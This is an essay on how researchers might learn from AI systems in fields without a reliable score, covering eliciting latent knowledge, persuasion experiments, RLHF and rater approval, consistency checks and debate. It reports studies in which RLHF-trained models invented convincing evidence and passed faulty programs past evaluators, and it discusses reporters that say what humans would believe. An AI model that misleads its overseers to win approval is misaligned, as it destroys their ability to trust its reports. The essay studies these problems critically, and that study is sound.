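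It helps to check what else the feature predicts. If fragment length identifies the clinic that drew the blood as well as it identifies Alzheimer's, differences between clinics may explain the result. If fragment length doesn't predict Alzheimer's among people from the same clinic, the hypothesis is probably wrong.

A feature can also be a familiar variable under a new name. We can check this by measuring how accurately known variables predict the feature, as with an unfamiliar direction in AlphaZero's activations. Ludwig and Mullainathan did this with demographics and facial traits. A description from a language model needs the same check, since it can make an old idea sound original. Asking experts also helps, if the list they see includes known hypotheses alongside the new ones.

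Some hypotheses are chance patterns. Of 2,478 measurements unrelated to the outcome, about 124 would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by luck. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) therefore combines a search for hypotheses across many features with formal tests designed for such searches. Resampling the same data, as Goodfire did to choose its 11 measurements, is weaker protection, because a coincidence among those patients will tend to appear in most of the resamples.

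Retraining can change an autoencoder's features, so researchers should also repeat the search with a retrained one. A hypothesis that appears in only one run might still be true, but that run alone is weak evidence for it.

New data are most convincing when they come from somewhere the hypothesis could easily fail. Testing it on cases set aside from the original data reveals chance patterns but misses most artefacts. Data from another hospital or county can also reveal many of those artefacts. Cases built to break the hypothesis are better still, as the false conjecture about knots shows.

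### Proofs before understanding

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased model, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web.

A Lean proof is a very strong check, since it doesn't depend on the model's or the reader's opinion, or on a sample of cases. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim, because a badly chosen definition can make a theorem trivial. After that, mathematicians can rely on the result without reading the proof.

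They may also learn very little from it. The knot theorem introduced the natural slope, a geometric quantity that mathematicians can use elsewhere. A proof can be correct without giving its readers any such idea, much like an entry in a chess endgame table. Reading all the manuscripts, at a week each, would also take one mathematician about 14 years.

Mathematicians who have studied a proof could try to use its main idea on a related problem without the model, as a test equivalent to the grandmasters' new puzzles. They could also say which assumption the proof needs most and where it would fail without it. Such tests are slow and depend partly on other mathematicians' judgement, so certified results could accumulate much faster than anyone understands them.

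### Who made the discovery

An experiment can show that a finding is true without showing where the idea came from. On 23 September 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic said its model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times then asked, in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, how much of the discovery was Claude's. A group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude.

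Both accounts could be true, since "helped" can mean anything from contributing an original idea to writing a useful summary. The difference matters to anyone hoping to learn from the model, because if the essential idea was already in the Copenhagen group's findings, Claude got it from people and everyone else could have learned it from them too.

This problem hardly arises with AlphaZero, which was trained without any human games. A language model is trained on an enormous amount of human writing, and its users add more in every conversation. An idea that is new to every expert who reads the model's answer may still come from an obscure paper or from notes a user pasted into the prompt.

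Companies and their collaborators also have reasons to emphasise the machine's part. Davis made this point about the knot theorem, which would have received far less attention if the mathematicians had found it with ordinary statistics. He did not accuse anyone of misreporting.

Good records would settle some of these disputes. Researchers could save everything they gave the model and note what they believed before they asked. They could then rerun the same model many times without their unpublished findings and count how often it reached the same idea. If it never did, the findings were probably essential. If it often did, the model could have found the idea without them, though it might still have picked it up from a published paper in its training data. To rule that out, someone would have to search the training data, which outside scientists usually can't do.

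## What goes wrong when no reliable score exists

A larger study could settle whether the blood test for Alzheimer's works, but no study could settle whether a hospital should give its last intensive-care bed to the patient most likely to survive or the one who has waited longest. Political strategy and research judgement (choosing which research is worth doing) fall somewhere in between. A campaign manager sees the election result but never learns how a different strategy would have done, and a funder never sees what the rejected projects would have found.

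In chess and Go, researchers used game results to show that the system was better, choose what to extract from it and confirm that learners had improved. Suppose instead that a language model gives advice on ethics, strategy or research and often disagrees with experts.

### Disagreement with experts is ambiguous

Imagine that an expert and a system answer the same yes-or-no questions, such as whether a proposed project will succeed. The expert is right with probability e and the system with probability s, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the chance that it is the system is

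P(system right | disagreement) = s(1 − e) / [s(1 − e) + e(1 − s)]

If the expert is right 70 per cent of the time and the system 80 per cent, then in 100 questions we expect 24 where only the system is right and 14 where only the expert is. The system is right in 24 of these 38 disagreements, or 63 per cent, so the expert should usually defer to it. If the system is right only 60 per cent of the time, it is right in 18 of 46 disagreements, or 39 per cent, and the expert should usually ignore it.

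Counting disagreements with the expert could tell the two systems apart, since the worse one disagrees more often, but only if we know how accurate the expert is and whether the errors are independent. A language model learns from human writing, so it probably shares some human mistakes. Suppose the worse system and the expert are both wrong on 16 questions in 100, where independence would predict 12. They then disagree on 38 questions, just as the better system and the expert do, but the worse system is right on only 14 of them. We could not tell from the answers alone which system we had.

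A system can also be more accurate than experts overall and still be unreliable when it contradicts a strong expert consensus. If experts are right 95 per cent of the time on questions where they nearly all agree, and the system is right on 80 per cent of those questions, it will be right in only 17 per cent of the disagreements. Those disagreements would especially interest anyone looking for machine-only knowledge, because an idea that almost every expert rejects is likely to be new.

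When a model gives a strange answer about the intensive-care bed, there is no match result to show whether it is an insight or a mistake. A good record in mathematics or programming would help us judge the answer only if models that are accurate in those fields also tend to be accurate in ethics, and we would need a score for ethics to check that.

### Approval as a stand-in for quality

Researchers searching for concepts in AlphaZero could rely on the program's preferences because it learned them from game results. Language models learn many of their preferences through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and further training makes the language model more likely to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

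*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) distinguishes how often answers are correct, how often people with limited time think they are correct, and the reward model's prediction of what those people will think. RLHF increases the third, and developers hope the other two will rise with it.

People tend to prefer correct answers when they can recognise them, but they also favour answers that sound confident, run long or agree with them. Suppose that in 100 pairs of answers, the one the model ranks higher is more accurate in 65 and more confident in 95. A method that looks for whatever best separates the higher-ranked answers from the lower-ranked ones will find confidence before accuracy.

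The filters in the AlphaZero method would not necessarily remove the mistake. The teachability test measures how well a student learns to agree with its teacher, so sounding confident could pass because it is easy to learn. The novelty test would probably reject sounding confident because it is not new, but it would accept a new way of winning approval.

Better raters would reduce the problem but not solve it. People don't yet have machine-only knowledge, so even excellent raters may mark it down. A model trained on their ratings would learn to prefer the familiar answer, and researchers comparing its preferences would find what the raters already believed.

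### Reporting what people would believe

Another approach is to skip the model's preferences and train it to report what it knows. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center, why this may fail even if the model has the knowledge.

Their main example is an AI system that predicts the video from a security camera pointed at a diamond in a vault. To predict the video well, the system may have to represent events that don't appear on camera, such as a thief placing a picture of the diamond in front of the lens. We can't see the theft in the predicted video, so we train a second component, called a reporter, to read the system's activations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" We train it on cases that people can label correctly.

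At least two kinds of reporter would do well in this training. A direct translator reports what the system represents about the diamond. A human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would believe and reports that.

| What happens in the vault | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | Diamond | "Still there" | "Still there" |
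| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | "Gone" | "Gone" |
| A thief takes it behind a picture | Diamond | "Gone" | "Still there" |

The training cases all resemble the first two rows, where both reporters are right, so training does not favour the direct translator. If someone labels a case like the third row from the video alone, the label will be wrong and training will favour the human simulator. The human simulator might also be easier for a network to learn.

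The Alignment Research Center offered prizes for solutions and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* describes the main types, with a counterexample to each. One proposal uses the example of thieves who raise a screen in front of the camera, faster each time. Once the screen goes up between two frames of the video, the human simulator's answer switches abruptly from "gone" to "still there", although events in the vault have hardly changed. We could therefore penalise reporters whose answers jump when the system's activations change only slightly. The counterexample is a system that stores its beliefs as something like sentences. Inserting the word "not" would change its activations only slightly but reverse the meaning, so an honest reporter's answers would jump too.

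These counterexamples show that a proposal could fail under pessimistic assumptions, but they give little evidence of how often it would. For one proposal, the center expected that in practice a trained system would translate directly in some places and imitate people in others.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) argues that the gap between what models know and what they report can already be studied empirically. It cites research in which models could estimate whether their own answers were correct, and research that found truth-related directions in models' activations without using labels. This is good evidence that models can know more than they say. But the researchers could recognise this knowledge because they could test it on questions with known answers.

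Knowledge that people lack is also harder to translate. *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI system's model of the world and a person's. A person and a system that predicts camera footage can both represent a diamond. But if a system judges research proposals by some property that no scientist has thought of, an honest reporter has nothing in the scientist's model to map it to.

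The same ambiguity arises with a language model trained on reviewers' scores for research proposals. If we ask which of two projects is better, its answer may be a prediction of which one will discover more, or of which one reviewers would like. The two predictions will usually agree, and when they differ, the second will sound more reasonable to reviewers. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* gives a comic example of a model that has learned to say what people believe. Someone asks it for a superintelligent insight, and is delighted when it replies, "All problems are caused by your outgroup."

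### Persuasion can look like learning

Suppose an ethicist talks to a language model for an hour and changes her mind about the intensive-care bed. She might have learned something, or the model might simply be persuasive. Researchers can measure persuasive skill, though not ethical insight, and AI systems are now very persuasive.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked people in Britain to rate their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100. The participants then had a text conversation with an AI system or a human persuader and rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters helped choose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They moved opinions 8.3 points further than a neutral conversation did, and the AI systems moved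 opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

The AI systems' advantage in persuasion seems to come from the amount of information they give. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited a system to messages of human length at human typing speed, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had trained against the AI that beat them. Across groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted changes in opinion better than the number of accurate claims did.

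Participants could hardly tell when a persuader's claims were false. The share of inaccurate claims correlated at only 0.05 with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Their feeling that they had learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. So if the ethicist says she learned a lot from the model, that is weak evidence that she did.

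The AI systems argued for whichever position the researchers gave them, so the changes in opinion don't show whether those positions were right. A model that gave an ethicist sincere advice might lead her to a better view, but we couldn't infer that from her change of mind, because a system that argues without regard for the truth can also change people's minds.

Experts may be harder to persuade than these participants. The AI systems' advantage over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about an issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. But these figures only compare AI with human persuaders, and don't show how much an AI system could change a specialist's views.

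How long a new opinion lasts is at best a rough guide to whether it was an improvement, because people forget things they have learned and can hold on to a mistake for decades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This drop is only weak evidence that participants had been persuaded without learning anything.

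### Models trained to please their raters

Hackenburg and colleagues instructed their systems to persuade, whereas Wen and colleagues asked whether ordinary RLHF could make a model more convincing without anyone intending it. In one task, the model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers. In another, it wrote programs. People had three minutes to judge an answer and ten minutes to judge a program.

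After RLHF, people approved the model's output more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points depending on the setting, but its accuracy barely changed. On the story questions, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent with one reward model and from 46.7 to 70.2 per cent with another. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 29.6 to 47.9 per cent. The trained model invented more convincing evidence for its answers, and some of its faulty programs passed every test the evaluators wrote.

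Later work found serious problems with this experiment, which had looked like direct evidence that approval can rise without quality. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that training had cut the stories so short that the language model could not have worked out the correct answer in about 86 to 88 per cent of cases. The reward model never saw the stories, so it could only judge whether an argument sounded good. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly.

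Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the three settings with a newer model and the full stories, and accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. When they kept the newer model but again withheld most of the stories, accuracy stayed close to guessing, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the tests with human judges or retrain the model for the programming task. They do not dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

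Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They argued that developers with limited computing power often shorten long inputs, and that withholding the story from the reward model represented people without time to check a long document.

The original experiment is now weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. The critique is more convincing on this point than the reply, since a developer who wanted accurate answers would let the model read the story. But training improved accuracy when the model and its judge could both consult the story, and had almost no effect on accuracy when they couldn't. That comparison is still informative about fields without a score, such as ethics, where the judge has no equivalent of the story to consult.

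### The case for extracting knowledge anyway

There are three good arguments for trying to learn from models in these fields despite all this. One is that a model may combine human knowledge that no single person has. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, identifies five ways in which a system trained only to imitate people could surpass them:

- It can average out the random errors in different people's answers.
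- It can answer each question like the specialists who usually write about it.
- It can combine facts that different people know.
- It can start from better assumptions and find a pattern in people's observations that they missed.
- It can learn tacit knowledge, which people use in their judgements but can't state.

A numerical example illustrates his model of the third. Suppose a campaign's success depends on three tactics, and each adds a fixed amount to its score if used and subtracts the same amount if not. One organiser has seen a campaign with all three score 8 and one without the second tactic score 4. She can infer that the second tactic is worth 2, because dropping it replaces +2 with −2. Another organiser has seen the full campaign score 8 and one without the third tactic score 6, so he can infer that the third is worth 1. Neither has enough information to predict the score of a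 campaign that uses only the first tactic, but a model that has learned from both can calculate it as 8 − 4 − 2 = 2, since dropping the second tactic lowers the score by 4 and dropping the third lowers it by 2.

This argument holds fairly well for political strategy and research judgement. Thousands of organisers and scientists have seen how particular choices turned out, and no one could read all of their accounts. But the argument depends on their having observed real results, which in effect gave each of them a small score for the model to combine. Nobody has observed the moral value of giving a hospital bed to one patient instead of another, so a model trained on ethical writing combines opinions. Averaging opinions can remove random errors, but not biases that the writers share.

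Cunningham also warns that the argument works only if people mostly write about what they know. If the people who write most about a subject know least about it, an imitator will do worse than the average person. He gives partisan politics as a possible example, and moral questions could easily be another.

A model that predicts an experienced mediator's decisions may well have learned skills that the mediator can't explain, but it may also have learned the mediator's unstated prejudices. The network that predicted judges' decisions from mug shots had learned their tendency to release well-groomed defendants, which most judges would not want to teach. We need some way to tell which of the habits a model learns are knowledge.

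Cunningham found little evidence of models answering questions that no person could answer. He suggests that tests may fail to detect this ability because many use human answers as the answer key, so a model would be marked wrong for being right where people are mistaken. This is plausible, but it also means that those tests can't confirm that models outperform people.

### Contrasts inside the model

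A second argument is that the search for concepts doesn't need an outside score. Researchers can compare a model's activations for answers it prefers and answers it rejects, or for a statement and its negation, without asking anyone which is right. If models represent truth because doing so helps them predict text, one of the directions researchers find this way might track truth.

A direction in a model's activations that seems to represent truth might instead represent what most people believe, or what an educated person would say. All three directions would give the same results on questions that people answer correctly, and differ on questions that people get wrong, which are also the ones without reliable labels. So we could find the direction for truth and have no good reason to choose it over the others.

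Comparisons inside any network reflect what its training rewarded. AlphaZero was rewarded for winning, text-prediction models for matching what people wrote, and models trained with RLHF for getting approval.

Wen and colleagues tested a contrast of this kind. They subtracted a model's activations for one answer to the question "Are you a helpful AI?" from its activations for the opposite answer, and used the difference as a probe for wrong output. This type of probe was almost perfect on a model that earlier researchers had trained to write flawed programs, with an AUC of 99.3 per cent, but did little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' own model. One explanation is that their model didn't represent its wrong output as wrong. If so, the probe had nothing to detect, and making the model more honest would not have helped.

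This argument therefore holds for generating candidate ideas. With little effort, researchers can use internal contrasts to find ideas they would not have thought of, but the contrasts don't show that any of those ideas are good.

### Recognising an idea after seeing it

The most appealing argument is that experts can often recognise a good idea they could not have produced. A mathematician can check a proof she would never have found. In Cunningham's example, a model was trained on people's judgements to summarise text, and they preferred its summaries to human-written ones 70 per cent of the time. He adds that the human writers may not have been trying to meet the raters' standards.

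If experts can reliably recognise good suggestions, they can keep those and ignore the rest without knowing how accurate the model is. But reading a suggestion changes how they judge it. People who know an answer tend to overestimate how obvious it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. An expert who reads a well-argued strategy may feel that she half knew it already, when the argument has only made it seem familiar. The students at the Go school had a similar experience with their engine's moves, though a Go engine does tend to be right.

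Hindsight bias makes the feeling of recognition poor evidence that an idea is right, though the idea may still be right. A bad idea with a good explanation can produce the same feeling, and a model trained on approval will tend to offer ideas that produce it.

Experts also make the opposite mistake of doubting good ideas, as when commentators suspected that move 37 was a blunder. If experts reject the strangest good ideas and accept attractive bad ones, most of what they keep could be wrong. Suppose 10 of a model's 100 unfamiliar suggestions are good, and experts accept 80 per cent of the good ones and 30 per cent of the bad. They will accept 8 good suggestions and 27 bad ones, so only about 23 per cent of those they accept will be good. Researchers would need a score to measure these rates, because all 35 accepted suggestions would seem right to the experts.

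Recognition does work when an idea contains something the expert can check separately. The ethicist can check a model's claim that her answers about two patients contradict each other by comparing the answers herself. A campaign manager can check a claim that a registration deadline falls before his main event by looking up the date. The expert is then relying on the answers or the calendar, not on how persuasive the model was. But the advice people most want is often a judgement of how to weigh many such points against each other, which an expert usually can't check separately.

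### Truths that are hidden and truths that are disputed

Questions of research judgement and political strategy have answers that are hard to observe. There is a fact about what a rejected project would have discovered, or at least how likely it was to succeed, even if nobody ever learns it, so it makes sense to say that a model is right about such questions 80 per cent of the time. Evidence occasionally turns up, as when another laboratory carries out the rejected project.

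The calculation about disagreements applies to research but may not apply to ethics. It does apply if moral realists are right that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Even then, we would have no agreed cases from which to estimate how accurate the model or the ethicists are.

Others deny that there are such truths. Some of them hold that moral claims express attitudes or depend on a society's standards. If no answer is correct independently of those attitudes or standards, it makes no sense to say that a model is right in 63 per cent of its disagreements with ethicists. The model could still be more consistent or better informed than the ethicists, and people might want to learn from it for those reasons, but calling it "superhuman" could not mean that it was closer to an independent truth.

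On a third view, the right answer is whatever people would agree on if they knew the relevant facts and thought carefully. Human judgement would then be part of what makes an answer correct, much as a sentence means what its speakers take it to mean. A human simulator would be doing roughly the right thing, but its training data would lead it to simulate raters in a hurry instead of what they would think after much more reflection. Kim and colleagues make a related point about language models in general, that even the concept of a "good" answer has blurry boundaries.

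Anyone who claims to have extracted moral knowledge from a model therefore has to say which of these they mean, because each requires different evidence. A realist needs some reason to think the model's judgements track moral facts. Someone who holds the third view needs evidence about what informed people would conclude, which experiments could at least approximate.

All three views allow for a difference between persuasion and learning, though in ethics it may depend more on how someone changed their mind than on what they concluded. If the ethicist changed her mind because the model invented a survival statistic, the model misled her, even if there is no moral truth. Many moral disagreements also include factual ones, which people can settle in the usual ways. Hospital records can show which patient is more likely to survive, but not how much the other patient's three days of waiting should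 count.

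## Substitutes for a score and how to test them

Without a reliable measure of who is right, researchers can still gather evidence about what a person has learned from a system. The evidence can support four claims: that the person has learned the system's view, that the view is coherent, that it is true, or that it is useful. Some of these claims can be true while others are false. For example, a reviewer might learn to predict exactly which research proposals a model rates highest, and choose worse projects as a result.

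| Substitute | What a good result supports | How a bad idea could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction test | The person has learned the system's view | The system is wrong and the person now shares its mistake |
| Consistency checks | The view is coherent | The system applies a bad rule consistently |
| Unsupervised search for truth | The view may be true | The search found what people believe, or something irrelevant |
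| Agreement among systems | The view is somewhat more likely to be true | The systems learned the same mistake from similar data |
| Debate before a judge | The view survives objections that the judge can follow | Both debaters miss the flaw |
| Blind expert ratings | Experts like the view whatever its source | The experts share a blind spot |
| Waiting for outcomes | The view is useful and perhaps true | The measured outcome leaves out something important |

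### Predicting the system's judgement

Kim and colleagues suggest treating a concept as a function, c = f(x, y). For example, x could be a call for research proposals, y a proposal, and c the model's verdict on whether the proposal is good. After the lessons, the learner guesses c for new proposals, and we compare the guesses with the model's verdicts, which we can do without knowing whether the verdicts are right.

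Kim and colleagues did not run this test, but the participants who learned to predict a network's ratings of mug shots took a very similar one. Their success shows that people can learn how a system evaluates something they had not noticed before.

The result needs a baseline. Suppose a reviewer and a model each choose one proposal from each of 100 pairs, and they agree on 70 pairs before any teaching. A reviewer who learned nothing could predict the model's choice in those 70 by repeating her own. Testing her only on the other 30 would be worse, because she could get them all right by reversing her own choices. The test should mix both kinds of pair without labelling them, and we should report her score on each kind separately. If she predicts the model's choice in 62 of the 70 pairs where they agreed and 18 of the 30 where they disagreed, she has learned something about where the model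 differs from her.

Kim and colleagues also point out that a model's judgments of quality depend partly on how people word the request. We should repeat the test with different wording. If the judgments change, the reviewer may have learned how the model responds to one prompt.

If researchers can't query the model's concept, Kim and colleagues recommend measuring performance on the final task, such as by a chess player's rating. That again requires a score. The prediction test can therefore replace a score only for checking that the learner understood the lesson.

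### Consistency checks

We can sometimes show that a system is wrong without knowing the right answer. If a model gives Argentina a 50 per cent chance of winning the World Cup and a 40 per cent chance of surviving the group stage, at least one forecast must be wrong. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this idea into a general test:

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

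People can verify P, a relation between the inputs. If P holds, the correct answers must satisfy another relation, Q. Here P is that a team has to survive the group stage to win, and Q is that the team must be at least as likely to survive that stage as to win.

"Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks" tested Leela Chess Zero, which plays far better than any person, for consistency. Rotating or reflecting a board with no pawns and no castling rights should not change its evaluation, and neither should playing the only legal move. Leela's evaluations run from −1 to +1. Evaluations that should have matched differed by more than 0.5 in 0.09 per cent of the 200,000 pawnless positions and 0.01 per cent of the 400,000 forced-move positions.

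Such failures are rare but can be serious. In a position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68 per cent chance of winning, then cut the estimate to zero after its own recommended move. Searching eight times as many positions reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. Leela is still a much better guide than any grandmaster, so an inconsistency is a reason to distrust particular judgements but not necessarily to stop learning from it.

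Fluri and colleagues also asked GPT-4 for forecasts. In 10.9 per cent of cases, its probabilities that an event would and would not happen added up to less than 0.8 or more than 1.2. Rewording a question changed the forecast by more than 0.2 in 12.5 per cent of cases. The forecasts failed the test for Bayes' rule, which requires P(A|B)P(B) to equal P(B|A)P(A), in 58.8 per cent of cases. That figure isn't comparable with the other two because the researchers took the square root of the difference between the two sides before applying the 0.2 threshold, so a difference of just over 0.04 counted as a failure.

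Instructing GPT-4 to also answer the opposite question reduced its failures on negation from 10.9 to 2.9 per cent, but its failures on rewording rose from 12.5 to 17.3 per cent. So if developers have trained a model to pass a check, passing it is weak evidence that the model is generally coherent. Researchers should keep some checks secret from the developers.

In the legal experiment, GPT-3.5 decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases it refused bail, then granted it after the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse. These models date from 2023, and newer ones probably do better on such simple checks, but the method doesn't depend on the model.

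Passing these checks shows much less than failing them does. A model that ranked research proposals by length would pass nearly every check that left their length unchanged. The checks also need rules that people accept independently. Changing a patient's name shouldn't affect who gets an intensive-care bed, but ethicists disagree about whether changing the patient's age should.

### Searching for truth inside a model

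A statement and its negation can't both be true. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) used this fact in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* to look for truth in a language model's activations without labels.

They start with yes-or-no questions, such as whether cats are mammals, and write each one twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". They record the activation for each version. From every "Yes" activation they subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations, and they do the same for "No", so that the search doesn't simply find the last word. They then fit a linear probe that gives each version a probability of being true. Training minimises the average of

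[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

Here p⁺ is the probability for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version. The first term is zero when the two add up to 1. The second prevents the probe from giving everything a probability of one half. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 produce a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 produce 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

Averaged over five models, the unsupervised probes were right 71.2 per cent of the time, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers, corrected for bias towards one answer. Probes trained with labels reached 83.7 per cent. When prompts contained wrong answers to earlier questions, the accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, but the unsupervised probe stayed above 80 per cent. This suggests that the model still represented the right answers when it gave wrong ones.

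The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", because a probe with every answer reversed can have the same loss. Burns and colleagues graded both versions and took the more accurate one, which requires knowing some answers. They also describe a way to choose without labels, at least in principle, using statements joined with "and".

The larger problem is that many features satisfy the same equation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that a probe for any yes-or-no property of the questions can achieve the lowest possible loss. For example, a probe could set p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 for every question with more than ten words, and do the reverse for all others. Both terms of the loss would then be zero, although the probe's outputs don't depend on which answer is true.

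The proof shows only that such probes exist, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments to see whether training finds them. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts containing film reviews. Unsupervised methods often learned to detect the added word, while their accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50 per cent, no better than guessing. When the prompts instead included the opinion of a character called Alice, the methods learned to detect her opinion.

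More recent methods work better, at least when the concept is familiar. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) search for a set of labels instead of a direction. They favour sets in which the model can predict each label from all the others, and penalise contradictions. In one task, the model had to tell which of two blog posts a man had written. Five people averaged 60 per cent accuracy on a sample of the test pairs. The method reached 80 per cent without being given any labels, the same accuracy as training with correct labels.

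That is good evidence that researchers can get better answers from a model than people could have given. But the people didn't themselves learn to recognise the authors, and everyone already understood the question. The researchers also tested their method on a made-up preference for poems that mention the sun. It did no better than guessing, because nothing the model had learned about good poems favours mentioning the sun.

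In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several methods under conditions closer to those in fields without a score. When they asked whether politicians' statements were true, nearly all the methods tracked political leaning more closely than truth. They also mixed solutions to maths problems with political opinions that have no agreed answer, and the methods were about as confident about the opinions as about the maths. Combining methods helped only partly. These failures would be especially serious in ethics and political strategy, because the output would look like a confident answer and nobody would have labels to check it against.

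### Agreement among systems

If several separately trained systems reach the same unfamiliar conclusion, the conclusion seems less likely to be an accident of one training run. Suppose three systems each answer 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly, with independent errors. When all three agree, they are right 98 per cent of the time. Suppose instead that all three get the same 15 per cent of the questions wrong, and that their errors on the rest are independent. Each system is still right 80 per cent of the time overall, but when all three agree, they are right only about 83 per cent of the time.

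Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies, so choosing the most accurate models makes their wrong answers more likely to match.

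Models that have little in common can also choose the same wrong answer because it seems plausible. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore compares the agreement between each pair of models with how often other models choose the same wrong answer. This helps identify models that share a source of error. But a learner who counts votes will adopt a popular wrong answer whether or not the models share a source of error.

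In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent. The best single model was right on 90.5 per cent, but people without the answer key would not have known which model was best.

Asking one model repeatedly is weaker still. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed sets of 50 answers to the same question. On graduate-level science questions where at least 80 per cent of GPT-4.1's answers agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48 per cent of the time. Agreement correlated weakly with accuracy in every model he tested.

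Disagreement between AI systems may be more useful than agreement. If a second system rejects the first one's unfamiliar idea, at least one of them is wrong, so we have a reason to look more closely before teaching the idea to anyone.

### Debate before a judge

In a debate, two models argue for different answers, and a human judge who knows less than they do picks the winner. Proponents hope that exposing a false claim is easier than defending it, because an honest debater can point to the one step that fails and the judge then has to check only that step.

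In a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, AI models debated questions about a story that the judges could not read. Judges found the right answer more often after a debate than after hearing a single model argue for one answer. The debaters could quote the story, and a program confirmed that the quotations were real, so the judges had something to rely on besides the debaters' skill at arguing.

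We expect debate to work best on points of this kind. A debater can expose an opponent's invented survival statistic if the judge can look it up. If both sides accept the facts about two patients but disagree about how much waiting time should count, the judge may have no decisive step to check and may choose the more persuasive side.

Debate also does little to catch shared errors, since two copies of a model may overlook the same objection. Researchers can partly measure this problem by planting a flaw in an argument and counting how often the opposing model finds it. They can also have the models argue for the wrong side in cases with known answers. If judges choose the wrong side nearly as often as the right one, the debates are mainly measuring persuasiveness.

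### Blind ratings, before and after the work

Experts often judge ideas without knowing who or what produced them. This prevents them from favouring people over machines, or the reverse, but it doesn't make their judgements accurate. One study allows a direct check of accuracy because its authors had the ideas carried out.

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers to carry out research ideas that experts had rated blind in an earlier experiment. Some of the ideas came from human researchers and others from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The recruits were each randomly assigned an idea on a topic they had chosen, and spent about 100 hours on average carrying out the project and writing a short paper. They could adjust details of the experiments but not the central method. Other experts then reviewed the papers, again without knowing where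 the ideas came from.

| Average rating, 1 to 10 | Human ideas before | Model ideas before | Human ideas after | Model ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 5.78 | 4.90 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 5.65 | 4.48 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 6.00 | 4.78 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 5.38 | 3.97 | 3.41 |

The model's ideas scored higher than the human ones on all four measures before the work, and lower on all four afterwards. Their scores clearly fell more than those of the human ideas, but the final difference between the two groups was not statistically significant when the researchers counted each idea once. So the study shows that the model's lead in the first ratings disappeared once there were results to look at, but it doesn't establish that the human ideas were better.

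The reviewers' comments help to explain why. Before the experiments, they often assumed the method would work and judged how interesting it would be if it did. Afterwards, they noticed weak results, missing comparisons and high computing costs. Six of the model's ideas also relied on expensive studies with human raters, which the people doing the work replaced with automatic ratings. Leaving these six out did not change the conclusions. One idea involved a dataset that turned out not to exist.

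The first ratings also did little to predict which ideas would do well. The correlation between overall ratings before and after was −0.09 for the model's ideas and 0.16 for human ideas. The samples are small, however, and with 24 ideas a correlation of −0.09 is compatible with a true value from about −0.5 to 0.3. All the ideas were about prompting language models, and the model that generated ideas dates from 2024, so results might differ for newer models and other kinds of research.

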